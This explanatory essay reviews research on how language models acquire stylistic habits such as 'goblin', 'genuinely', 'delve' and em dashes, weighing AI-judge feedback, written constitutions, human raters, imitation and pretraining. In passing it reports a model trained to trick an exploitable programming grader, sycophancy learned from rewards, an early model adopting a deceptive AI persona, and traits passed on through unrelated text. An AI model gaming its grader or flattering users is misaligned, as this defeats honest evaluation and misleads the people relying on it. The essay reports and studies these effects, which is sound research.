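OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward signal came from an AI judge, a reward model trained on human labels, or both. The case shows how a rewarded tic can grow and spread, but it does not show that this is specific to AI feedback, because a reward model trained only on the choices of people who enjoy whimsy could have had the same effect.

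### How far a rewarded style travels

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recreated part of the goblin case to study what keeps a habit within one setting. The researchers had a small model answer thousands of prompts with the word "goblin" in every answer. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on these answers, using a different system prompt for each copy, and tested every copy under its own prompt and under others.

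When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others, and the Llama model did so in 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the rest.

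Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a default persona, the manner an assistant adopts without special instructions. They suggest that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes it also affects other settings. They measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, and compared this with how strongly the learned behaviour was confined to its training setting. Across goblins and three other behaviours, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

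This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which a habit rewarded under the Nerdy prompt did spread, but a second experiment suggests how both could be true. After goblin training under a persona prompt alone, the model mentioned goblins in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When it had first had goblin training without any system prompt, the figure was 68.0%. The first stage produced 46.4% by itself, so the later persona training added more than 20 points, whereas on its own it had almost no effect under other prompts. Developers could create similar conditions by reusing goblin-filled answers as ordinary training examples. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues' goblin models learned by imitating answers that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's model learned from rewards for a style that only sometimes included it.

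Rewarding a behaviour in one setting can also spread it to others. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems whose automatic grader could be tricked. The system prompt during training described an expert Python programmer. After training, the model tricked the grader in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. Before training, it had never done so under any of these conditions. Tricking a grader is a strategy rather than a style, but the model had again been rewarded in only one setting.

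*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a case closer to style, in a model learning to write small software tools. Early in training, programs divided into several helper functions passed more tests and so received higher rewards. A few steps later, the model was writing elaborate helpers even in programs that no longer defined the tool's required function under its declared name, so the tool failed. The researchers infer that the model had come to associate helper functions with high reward, but they saw this in one training run and did not test the explanation separately.

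A model that loses variety on some problems can also lose it on others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked models as they trained on problems with checkable answers. As the models settled on particular answers to the problems they could solve, their answers to unsolved problems also became less varied. No correct answer to those unsolved problems had earned a reward, so the loss of variety must have come from elsewhere in the training.

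### Repeated rounds

Several recent experiments repeat a training step and measure how the text changes, although none tracks a stylistic tic through successive rounds of an AI judge's verdicts. The simplest ones involve no judge. *Break Step* (2026) trained eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own writing. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so only text passed from one generation to the next. All eight models lost variety in their vocabulary, some much faster than others. Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can therefore narrow its language even when no judge favors particular words.

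*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) found that when models trained over nine generations on samples that excluded their least probable choices, the number of different words they used fell in every setting. In one setting, a small Qwen assistant used the remaining words more evenly, but this depended on a sampling rule that discouraged repetition. Without the rule, evenness fell too. A diversity measure based only on how evenly a model spreads its words could therefore miss a shrinking vocabulary.

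Training with rewards has reduced variety less, at least over short periods. *REI* (2026) trained models to propose ideas for software projects. Over 50 training steps, the share of distinct word pairs in their text fell by about 2% with the paper's own method and by 3–8% with the methods it was compared against. *DIVE* (2025) compared ordinary self-improvement, in which a model learns from its own answers over several rounds, with a version designed to keep the answers varied. The modified version produced more varied answers in every round on all six measures, and its advantage grew over successive rounds. Differences between training methods can therefore accumulate, but a general measure of variety doesn't identify which phrases have become dominant.

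When a model judges its own answers, each round changes the judge as well as the writer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an idealised version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. In the amplification formula, this reward raises each answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β before the probabilities are rescaled. When β is 1, the probabilities are squared. If a prompt has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. An answer that starts at 2% nearly disappears. A pure preference for familiar text would therefore entrench habits that are already common, but a rare word like "goblin" could become common only if the reward favoured the word or something that accompanies it.

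Real judges do not simply report probabilities, so the effect of a changing judge has to be measured. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured it with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about safety. They reversed some of the model's correct verdicts, so that only 72.1% agreed with a stronger model's, and trained it on the result. They then continued training from this first update in two ways. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 percentage points when the judge changed along with the writer, but by only 0.1 points when the original judge stayed fixed.

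Most of the additional damage therefore came from the judge changing, not from repetition alone. The result concerns quality, and the researchers reversed verdicts at random, so the errors did not consistently favour any way of writing. A fixed judge that consistently favours a phrase would be a different test. According to the formula, the phrase should keep spreading as long as each round starts from the previous round's model.

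## Whether a written constitution gives a model its vocabulary

In Constitutional AI, the judge reads a written principle before it chooses between two answers. If it slightly favours answers that sound like the principle, training could amplify that preference until the model being trained picks up words that its developers had used only to describe it.

An AI judge may favour a word because it appears in the constitution, or because it sounds like a quality the constitution promotes. A constitution about honesty could therefore encourage "honestly" without containing the word. Rewording the constitution would remove only the preference for matching words.

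### Stock reassurance in the first constitutional models

The earliest published case comes from the original experiments, in which Bai and colleagues found that models trained too long on AI feedback could become overly harsh or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model calls the idea false and harmful, then adds "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offers to listen, although the user has mentioned no personal trouble.

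None of the principles contains the boilerplate phrase. The closest is an instruction to rewrite an answer as a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist" would put it. The comparison principles also include requests for a friendly or cordial manner. The researchers had asked for something like this tone without supplying the words, which suggests that the judge was rewarding the tone rather than matching vocabulary.

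Human feedback had already produced some of the same reassurance. Bai and colleagues print answers from a constitutional model beside answers from an older assistant trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. The constitutional model wrote "I'm here to support you" to a user who described abuse by a husband, another who described abuse by a teacher, and a third who asked whether Asians can be trusted. The older assistant told the user abused by a teacher "You are not alone", and told a user whose boyfriend withheld food that they deserved respect and kindness, but it refused the question about Asians in one sentence. In these examples, the constitutional model mainly extended familiar reassurance to questions that didn't call for it. The printed answers are too few to show how often either model gave such reassurance.

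Bai and colleagues thought that rewording the principles and varying them between comparisons made the answers better and more diverse, but they based this on their impression from reading the answers. They also expected that developers could use the method to change a model's "writing style, tone, or personality".

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic applied the method to personality, beginning with Claude 3 in 2024, and called this character training. Researchers listed traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude generated user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several answers to each, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted its character. A reward model then learned from the rankings. Researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, but people did not label the answers. Because the rankings covered manner as well as content, they could easily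 have rewarded answers in which Claude merely said it had a trait.

A longer document later replaced the short lists. In November 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce about 14,000 tokens of text describing its values. He regenerated the text ten times and found almost no differences, which suggested that the model had memorised it. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the text was based on a real document and wrote "we did train Claude on it, including in SL". SL stands for supervised learning, so the model could have learned the document's wording by imitation as well as through feedback.

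In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution of more than 35,000 tokens. The text describes the constitution as crucial to training and as the final authority on Claude's intended character, although some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic's announcement says that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers. It does not give the amount of each kind of data or the prompts used for ranking. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Claude is given the whole document, an extract or a summary when it ranks answers, or which draft Anthropic used for each model.

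Documents about Claude can affect its behaviour through imitation alone, even when no judge rewards the resemblance. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes, an early version sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research. Anthropic thought this was probably because transcripts from that research were in the training data. Further training aimed at the problem mostly removed the behaviour. This example involves a persona rather than a favourite word.

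### The case of "genuinely"

In February 2026, a user counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in the constitution and pointed out that Claude Opus overused the same words. The user suggested RLAIF as one plausible cause. A judge that compares answers with the constitution may reward a similar style where this does not harm the rest of the answer. The user acknowledged that a different reward could also be responsible.

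As a rough benchmark, 46 uses in 35,000 tokens is about one every 760 tokens. If Claude used the words at the same rate in its answers, a 500-token answer would contain 0.66 of them on average. If the uses were scattered at random, about 48% of such answers would contain at least one. A much higher rate in ordinary conversation would mean that something had increased Claude's use of the words beyond the rate in the document.

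One answer did use "genuine" at several times the constitution's rate, with ten uses in about 1,000 words. The same user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whether any wording in the constitution might have strange effects on its behaviour. When the user asked about specific words, Claude named "genuinely" first and suggested that it could teach a model to perform sincerity. But a question about the constitution invites the constitution's vocabulary, and a model's account of its own habits is poor evidence of what happened in training.

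Another critic argued that the constitution had primed Claude to use the document's unusually frequent words more often. This critic ranked the constitution's words by how much more common they were there than in ordinary English. "Constraints" and "broadly" ranked highest, and "genuinely" came 21st. If frequency in the document were enough to create a habit, Claude should also overuse "broadly", which fits into almost any answer. Anthropic has not added "broadly" to the words it tells Claude to avoid, although a rise in such an inconspicuous word might have gone unnoticed.

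The critic also ran some quick tests comparing Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Such tests can show that newer models use certain words more often, but not why, because Anthropic also changed other parts of training between these models. The grouping is also uncertain, because the critic first treated Sonnet 4.5 as an older model for comparison but later listed it among those trained on the constitution.

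### Replies to the constitutional explanation

The influence could have run from Claude to the constitution. Anthropic credits "several Claude models" among the contributors, so a model that already overused "genuinely" could have put it into the draft. Training on the document would then have passed the word on to later models, much as reused answers may have done with OpenAI's goblins. But it is unclear from the credit whether Claude wrote passages or only commented on them.

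Some readers think a model obviously wrote much of the constitution. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) finds instead that the constitution's prose is easy and almost conversational, while Claude writes short, punchy sentences. If cmart is right, the constitution is a poor explanation for Claude's style as a whole, because a model that had learned its prose from the document should have picked up the document's sentence rhythm as well as an adverb.

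The timing is also unclear. Some users noticed the word in Sonnet 4.5, months before Anthropic published the constitution. The document could still be the source, because the version Weiss extracted from Opus 4.5 already describes Anthropic as a company that "genuinely believes" its technology may be dangerous. Earlier drafts may have contained the word too. Weiss reportedly could not get Opus 4 to reproduce the document, but a model may learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

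Models from other companies also seem to overuse "genuinely". Users report seeing the word in Gemini 3 and GPT-5, though perhaps less often than in Claude. Druck found that Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often as human writers. That figure isn't specific to "genuinely", but it shows that a model can overuse intensifiers without being trained to follow Anthropic's constitution. A cause common to several developers could explain part of Claude's overuse of the word, and the constitution could add to it.

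### Anthropic's instructions against the word

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, so outsiders can see when the company tried to suppress the habit. The Sonnet 4.6 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The Opus 4.6 prompt had the same instruction, but Willison (2026) noticed in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that it was gone from the Opus 4.7 prompt. It was also absent from the Fable 5 prompt but returned with Fable 5.1, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*.

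| Date of prompt, 2026 | Model | Instruction to avoid the three words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | No |
| June | Fable 5 | No |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Yes, with a reason |
| 9 November | Opus 5 | Yes, with a reason |

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explains that Claude is honest by default and that such words "come off as disingenuous". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) also tells Claude to avoid "not X, but Y" framing and stock phrases such as "honest caveat".

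Willison presumed that Anthropic dropped the instruction from the Opus 4.7 prompt because the new model no longer had the problem. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the later instruction a "hot fix" for a habit that was either hard to train out or reported too late. Breunig thinks Anthropic often targets such habits in training, which sometimes removes them for good, but that others return in a later model.

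If Opus 4.7 was trained on the constitution and lost the habit of using these words, then either the constitution alone does not produce the habit or other training can override it. The prompts cannot show whether this happened, because they record what Anthropic decided to forbid, not how often each model used the words.

The prompts themselves contain the forbidden word "genuinely". The Fable 5.1 version instructs Claude to acknowledge a bad experience with crisis services "proportionately and genuinely", and the Opus 5 version refers to what is "genuinely contested". A model could pick up the word from these passages during a conversation, even if training had no effect. Willison similarly suggests that an example involving a skateboarding axolotl might make Fable 5.1 slightly more likely to think of axolotls.

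Instructions can also affect style without supplying any vocabulary. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt points into dense paragraphs, as if writing bulleted lists without the bullets, and partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. If that is right, the models followed the instruction about bullets but still wrote in separate points.

### Reminders to sleep

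Claude's habit of reminding users to sleep concerns what it says rather than which words it uses, but the habit's origin is just as hard to establish. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of people on Reddit said Claude had told them to rest mid-session. Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another said the advice often came around 8:30 in the morning. Some found the reminders thoughtful and others found them annoying.

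Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. He did not give a cause, though the phrase might suggest that character training was responsible.

Quiroz-Gutierrez collected several explanations:

- Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suspects that Claude is repeating what its training texts contain in similar situations.
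- Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI laboratory, suggests a hidden instruction in the system prompt.
- Derikiants also suggests that Claude produces closing phrases when a conversation nearly fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.
- Some users suspect a deliberate wellbeing feature, or an attempt to save computing power by shortening sessions.

Quiroz-Gutierrez considers the users' theories unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it and Anthropic had recently secured much more computing capacity. The first objection is incomplete, since Claude can see how long the current conversation is.

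The February prompt for Sonnet 4.6 has no instruction about sleep. However, in it Anthropic asks Claude to watch for signs of mental health problems, to care for a person's "mental and physical wellbeing throughout the conversation", and not to encourage people to keep talking. Advice to go to bed would satisfy the last two requests. Anthropic also mentions in the prompt a reminder that it may add to a user's message in long conversations, but does not give the wording. Willison found that other parts of Claude's instructions are also unpublished, so an unpublished instruction about sleep is still possible.

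The constitution's concern for users could have contributed. "Wellbeing" ranked fourth in the critic's list of the constitution's distinctive words, and a judge asked to reward care might prefer an answer that ends by telling the user to rest. That advice would be kind in some conversations but out of place in most, like the reassurance in Bai and colleagues' models.

Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same conversations to one model under different conditions. If the system prompt is responsible, the reminders should largely disappear when developers use the model without that prompt. If the context window matters, they should become more frequent as it fills, whatever the topic or time of day. If the model is imitating human texts, they should be more common when users mention night or tiredness. To check whether the judge prefers reminders, researchers could show it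 pairs of answers that are identical except that one ends with a reminder.

### Separating the explanations

The explanations for "genuinely" also make different predictions. The table shows what each one predicts would happen if researchers replaced the word throughout the constitution, for example with "truly", and retrained the model.

| Explanation | Effect of replacing the word | Further evidence to look for |
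|---|---|---|
| The model imitates the document | "Genuinely" becomes rarer if the copy used as training text changes | Other frequent words from the document also become more common |
| The judge rewards matching words | "Genuinely" becomes rarer if the judge's copy changes | The judge starts to favour "truly" |
| The judge rewards sounding sincere | Little change | "Honestly" and "frankly" earn rewards too |
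| Earlier Claude models passed on the habit | Little change | The habit weakens when developers remove answers written by those models |
| Human raters or web text favour the word | Little change | Similar models develop the habit without any constitution |

A training experiment would need four copies of the same model. Two would train on the text of the original constitution and two on the edited version. Within each pair, one copy would receive feedback from a judge reading the original, and the other from a judge reading the edited version. Researchers could then separate the effects of imitation and feedback. They should count the word in ordinary answers about unrelated subjects, without a system prompt, so that Anthropic's instruction doesn't hide how often the models use it by default.

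*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) is a precedent for varying the principles. It tested whether one broad principle, such as "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. The researchers trained an assistant with feedback based on the broad principle and compared its harmfulness with that of an assistant trained on specific principles. A principle this short supplies almost no vocabulary, so if the assistant trained on it still produced stock reassurances, the words must have come from somewhere else.

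A simpler experiment would test only the judge. Researchers could write pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes the word "genuinely", then ask a judge to choose between them with the original constitution, with the edited one, and with none. If the judge preferred the word only with the original constitution, that would be direct evidence of matching. If it preferred the word under all three conditions, the preference would come from the judge rather than the constitution.

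The test needs many pairs because even a small preference matters. Researchers would need about 1,560 pairs per condition to distinguish a 55% preference in one condition from an even split in another, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same pairs in every condition could reduce that number. Anthropic has released the constitution for anyone to use without permission, so outsiders could run this experiment with any judge they have access to, but only Anthropic could repeat it with the judges and prompts it used to train Claude.

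## Human raters, imitation and pretraining as sources of the same habits

A model can develop a habit of using a word such as "genuinely" without any AI judge. Human raters may like the word, the model may copy it from another model's answers, or it may come from the web text used in pretraining. Researchers have studied these possibilities most closely for "delve", which ChatGPT was known for overusing by early 2024.

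### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024. They excluded words whose rise had an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and stopped when they had 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. In the published abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words between 2020 and 2024, and "underscores" from 4.50 to 45.19.

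The 21 words Juzek and Ward studied were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and other likely training texts than in ChatGPT's abstracts. One popular theory is that raters in countries such as Nigeria passed on words from their own varieties of English. Juzek and Ward found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common, but most of their samples contained only about a million words, too few to measure how often a word as rare as "delve" is used.

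They also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 using per-word entropy, a measure similar to the surprise score. For the base model, human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's (1.633) were about equally unpredictable. For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) were clearly more predictable than human ones (1.051). The later training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing, but it included both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

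To test human taste directly, the researchers asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the 21 words. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other version about 58% of the time, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. ChatGPT wrote the test abstracts following instructions to include certain words, which may have made those versions worse.

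The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided some of these problems. Juzek and Ward had the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" was 84 times as common in the Instruct version's text as in the base version's, and the verb "underscore" was 29 times as common. They then had the Instruct version write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any that contained "delve" or another notorious word, and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained more of the words that the Instruct version overuses.

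The study had 400 participants, recruited mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Excluding nearly half of them, mainly for failing attention checks, left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. The figure was 54.5% for pairs without the adjective "nuanced" and 46.6% for pairs with it, so this word may also have become suspect.

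The evidence for a preference is weaker than the main test suggests. That test found 52.4% significantly different from 50%, but it treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so on that analysis 52.4% is not clearly different from 50%.

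Even if the preference is real, it is small. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.10. With the penalty β set to 0.1, one round of training would multiply the odds of an answer heavy in the preferred words by about 2.6. Even if "underscore" alone had caused the preference, making it 29 times as common would take four such rounds or a weaker penalty. Part of the increase may have come from copying example answers.

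Neither study trained a model on the participants' choices. If the words come from raters' taste, a model trained only on human labels should start using them, and training on labels from a different group of raters should produce different words. If they come from AI judges, the words should change when the judge does.

### A preference for familiar text

People may also favour familiar writing in general. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it with findings in psychology that people judge easily processed text to be more truthful and better. They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset where people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher average per-token probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. An answer's chance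 of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer than when it was one standard deviation less typical.

Zhang and colleagues model the reward as the answer's true value plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Substituting this into the usual training objective gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

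When answers are equally good, training therefore makes the already probable ones more probable, as in the idealised model that rewards its own probabilities. Because typicality acts as a tie-breaker, the effect should be greatest for jokes and stories, where many answers are equally good.

The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which would eliminate almost all variety. However, the estimates of α are based on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent exponent is only about 1.06. The effect can still be large, because whole answers differ greatly in probability. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another has a reward advantage of about 0.35, enough to multiply its relative probability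 by 33.

A preference for typical text is a better explanation for the similarity of assistants' answers than for their use of "nuanced" or "delve". Llama's base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, so the word was not typical to begin with.

Typicality bias also doesn't distinguish human feedback from AI feedback. An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They did so 56–61% of the time for a set of human ratings and 58–60% for a set of GPT-4 ratings, but only 52–56% for human choices between summaries. These comparisons did not control for quality. To show that a judge had added the style of its model family, researchers would need to find that its labels favoured text especially familiar to that judge, not just text familiar to models in general.

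### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy arises in a similar way, because people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described answers in Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness data using 23 features and estimated how well each predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

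Agreement is often the right response, though, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to record whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The table compares the answer that people preferred with the alternative.

| Human preference data | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
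| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where the user's claim had some merit. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap varied by dataset. It was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study differences in values. Human feedback can therefore make models sycophantic, but how much depends on the raters, the questions and the instructions.

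AI judges can also teach sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B using AI judges whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. Sycophancy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model was trained on human or AI feedback. A better clue to the AI judge's influence would be agreement that changes with the wording of its rubric while the human data stays the same.

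### Easy techniques and undiscerning graders

A broader argument is that it matters little whether the grader is a person or a model. Some techniques impress readers at first sight, such as a catchy contrast, a dash that makes a sentence look sophisticated, or a metaphor that joins an abstract noun to a physical object. A model trained to score well will find them early because a simple rule can generate them. Graders who read quickly, or know little about the kind of writing they are grading, will reward them. The techniques become irritating only to readers who encounter them repeatedly.

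Human examiners can create the same incentive. Pupils writing a timed composition may learn to impress the examiner by opening with a proverb and replacing "walked" with a grander verb. Juzek and Ward similarly suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, because checking words is quicker than checking content.

The argument fits the finding by Findeis and colleagues that non-experts reward verbosity more than experts do, and that GPT-4 Turbo resembles the non-experts. It also explains why several companies' models share the same showy devices in fiction. It explains less well why one family of models prefers one easy technique and another family a different one. Better taste among graders would not fully solve the problem if they still saw only one answer at a time.

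Testing whether AI feedback causes a habit requires comparing human and AI graders with equally good judgement. If careless human grading produces the habit as readily as careless AI grading, and careful grading of either kind reduces it, then the quality of the grading is the cause. If the habit persists with a careful AI judge but disappears with equally careful people, that would point to AI feedback.

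### Copying another model's answers

A student model can acquire a teacher's habits through SFT, without anyone comparing two answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens. Suppose the teacher opens 30% of its answers with a stock phrase and the student initially does so in 2%. The average loss on this choice is 1.19, and it falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the student also uses the phrase in 30% of its answers.

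*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) divides a teacher model's text into tokens that carry skill and tokens that carry style, and notes that the style is often relatively easy to learn. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), researchers used an identical recipe to train copies of one small model on answers from different teachers. Students of a reasoning teacher scored 75.1 for the quality of their summaries, while students of an ordinary teacher of the same size scored 56.9. This gap was almost as large as the one between the teachers. The study measured quality, not style, but because only the teacher varied, it shows that a difference between students can come entirely from which model they copied.

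Imitation can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model OLMo 3 through training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

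| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model's examples came from more sources, including several GPT models. Models trained only on rewards, without SFT or DPO, kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety but were much less accurate. In the OLMo-2 and Zephyr experiment, SFT also accounted for nearly all of the increase in predictability, as measured by an outside model.

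The comparison between Think and Instruct does not isolate the teachers' influence, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model. Its DPO data also included pairs that a GPT model had judged, so AI feedback may have contributed to the 23-point loss. A loss of variety in meaning is also different from a verbal tic. On a story-writing task, for example, Think's vocabulary became more varied while the content of its stories became more alike. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which made up more than 90% of the loss on one programming test.

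*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), however, cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), SFT has no built-in tendency to increase or reduce variety and can even restore it, depending on the model and the data. This fits how imitation works, since a student model's output narrows when the examples it copies are narrow, but not necessarily when they are varied.

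The same arithmetic may help distinguish the effects of imitation from those of feedback. A student model that only imitates should use a phrase about as often as it appears in the training examples for similar prompts. Reward-based training can push the rate well above that.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Models seem to repeat some story elements far more often than the examples they learned from do. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories, using simple prompts like "Write a story". Eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", accounted for much of the similarity between the stories. At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and a lighthouse appeared in 51.2%.

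The researchers could trace the words only in OLMo 3, whose training data is public. "Elias" appeared 2.7 times per million words in published novels, 52.7 times in the post-training stories, and 2,428 times in the generated stories. Only about 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among preferred answers in the DPO data, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

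These figures make pretraining an unlikely source and suggest that preference training amplified a small number of examples. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steered models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice. But they did not count the words in the rejected answers, so it is unclear whether the preference labels favoured those words. Most training stories probably answered more specific requests than "Write a story". If lighthouses were common among the few answers to that bare request, imitation could explain more of the habit than the 4% suggests.

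### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Imitation can occasionally transmit a trait that is absent from the text, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model instructed to love cats wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

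Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. It occurred with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, but disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. In one case with LoRA, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only to about 13% with an empty prompt.

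Ordinary prose can carry such a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model instructed to love a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of it. A student may therefore still learn a teacher's liking for a word after that word is deleted from the teacher's answers. Students can learn most stylistic habits without this channel, though, because the habits are visible in the examples.

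### What base models already do

Few studies have compared habits in base models with those in finished assistants. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) examines the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Freeburg theorizes that models learn from web text full of markdown that a dash marks a boundary between ideas, and carry this into their prose.

Llama 3.1 8B's base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and also produced headings, lists and other markdown. The Instruct version used no em dashes. Among finished models from other companies, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95. Eight human essays averaged 3.23, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12.

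The base model already formatted its text, so formatting can arise without feedback. It used em dashes less often than most of the human essays did, so pretraining alone did not produce the overuse. Both observations rest on only ten samples from the base model. Freeburg attributes the differences between finished models to RLHF, but the companies' SFT data and other training also differ.

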